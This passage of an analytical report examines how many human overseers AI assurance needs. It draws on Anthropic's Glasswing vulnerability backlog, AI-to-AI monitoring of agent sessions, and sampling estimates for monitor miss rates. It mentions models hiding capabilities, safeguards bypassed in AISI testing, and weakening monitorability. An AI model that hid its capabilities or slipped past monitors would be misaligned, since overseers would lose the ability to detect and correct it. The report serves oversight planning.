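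The share of flaws fixed also depends on the denominator. The 217 fixed flaws are about 0.6% of the 37,966 that Anthropic's models had reported, but Anthropic (2026) includes every suspected flaw in that total, before anyone has checked it. They are 4% of the 5,276 entries left in the ledger after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 flaws patched, including cases where the maintainer never replied to the report. Those 629 are 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported.

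Anthropic's wider count of patches rose by 208 between September and November, from the 421 reported in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the repairs look almost stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the same period while the number of suspected flaws rose by 11,813. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic wants its project to look successful, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers. Even at the faster rate, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about three and a half years.

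Suspected flaws also wait for human review before they are reported to maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, had reviewed about 6,000 by hand and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. By early November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966. The reviewed share, which is close to a direct measure of coverage, fell from about 21% to 17% in less than a month because the models found suspected flaws faster than people could check them.

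Some maintainers now limit the reports they accept. According to KIberblick, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

These records are only indirect evidence about AI assurance, since most of the flaws are in ordinary software and its maintainers do the repairs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a closer case, in which researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had identified publicly, but many of the others still had no fix. Matthews doesn't give the dates of the private reports, and a wait of a few weeks would be normal.

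### People, access, time, money and authority

A system can go unreviewed even when there are plenty of qualified reviewers. One way to find the cause is to ask what adding another reviewer would change. If a developer won't let outsiders test a model, another outside reviewer won't help. If the developer allows two weeks of testing, a larger team can run more tests, but it can't observe how an agent behaves over a month.

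Project Glasswing gives some evidence that money affects how quickly flaws are fixed. Anthropic reports that one software release by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies can pay staff to make repairs, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. The companies' repairs don't appear in the public ledger, which covers only open-source software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project, so finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. The open-source backlog probably reflects a shortage of paid time more than a shortage of people who can fix software, so training more programmers would do little for a project that can't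 pay them.

How much authority overseers have is a separate problem from how many there are. According to the British announcement, AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. More red teamers might have found more weaknesses, but the companies still decide how to repair them and when to release the model. A regulator that responded to every unfixed weakness by hiring more testers could find more weaknesses without getting any more of them repaired.

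METR says it could raise the money for more staff, so its problem looks more like a shortage of people than a shortage of money, though having to compete with AI companies' pay is part of the reason. An employer survey could separate these causes by asking how many reviews didn't happen and the main reason for each.

### How automation changes the labour needed

AI can already do part of the oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The monitor can block an action or send it to a person, so people don't have to read everything.

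Suppose agents complete 100 million sessions a year and the monitor sends 0.1% of them to people. If each person can review 5,000 sessions a year, the work takes 20 people. With 4.6 times as many sessions, it takes 92. But if a better monitor sends only 0.02%, about 18 people are enough for the larger number of sessions, provided the monitor doesn't miss more of the serious cases.

Shared software also increases what each person can do. AISI has published parts of the software behind its evaluations, which saves other evaluators from building the same tools. Models have also improved quickly. Anthropic reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the software flaws in the CyberGym test at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

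The gain is smaller when only some steps speed up. Suppose people spend 70 hours of a 100-hour review running tests and reading outputs, and the other 30 deciding what the results mean. If AI does all the testing and reading, each person can do 3.3 times as many reviews. With 26% more people, the total number of reviews grows 4.2-fold, slightly less than the 4.6-fold growth in capacity. If people also need 15 hours per review to check the AI's work, the total grows only 2.8-fold.

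Judging test results is probably harder to automate than running the tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, advanced models in October 2026 reliably handled well-defined tasks from the group's own research but failed on the more open-ended parts. Running a fixed set of tests is well defined, but deciding whether a strange result is a bug, a lucky guess or a model hiding what it can do is much more open-ended.

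Automation can also move work from one person to another. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) offers projects a faster service that sends the model's reports without human review. Poireault reports that curl's maintainer analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't flaws. Six were real but of low severity, and the other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck. In Anthropic's reviewed sample, outside firms confirmed 94.2% of findings, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The two rates aren't directly comparable, and one project is a small sample, but skipping the review left curl's maintainer with a lot of checking.

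People also need to check the model's severity ratings. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Someone who relied on Claude's ratings would spend much of their time on flaws that maintainers consider less serious.

Agents are also difficult to monitor because they are changing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The findings come from AISI's tests of advanced models before release. In May, AISI had warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone acted to protect them. An unchanged monitor that worked well on last year's models may therefore need more human checking this year.

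Automation will probably greatly reduce the human hours needed for each routine test. AISI's results are a good reason not to cut staff for monitoring the most capable agents before someone has measured what the monitors miss.

### Evidence that fewer people would be enough

A fall in alerts isn't sufficient evidence, since a monitor that misses more cases also sends fewer to people. Reviewers have to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing serious, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number read). At that rate, 100 million sessions would include 100,000 serious cases. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would mean reading 300,000 sessions, which would take 60 people a year at the earlier reading rate, three times the 20 people who handle the alerts.

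It takes fewer resources to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. For evaluations and audits, a fair test would be to give the same systems to a full human team and to a smaller team with AI tools, then compare how many serious problems each finds. If the smaller team finds as many across dozens of systems, fewer people probably suffice for that kind of review. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models because of the trends that AISI found.

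Incident rates could provide a later check on whether there are enough overseers. If human hours per million sessions fall and serious incidents per million sessions don't rise, the remaining staff are probably coping. But this check only works if the staff cuts don't affect the people who find and record incidents, because a smaller team might notice fewer of them.

The test could be simpler for software flaws. Anthropic could randomly assign projects to receive either reviewed or unreviewed reports, then ask the maintainers how many hours they spend for each flaw they confirm. If both groups spent about the same time, Anthropic could stop reviewing reports by hand without passing the work on to maintainers.
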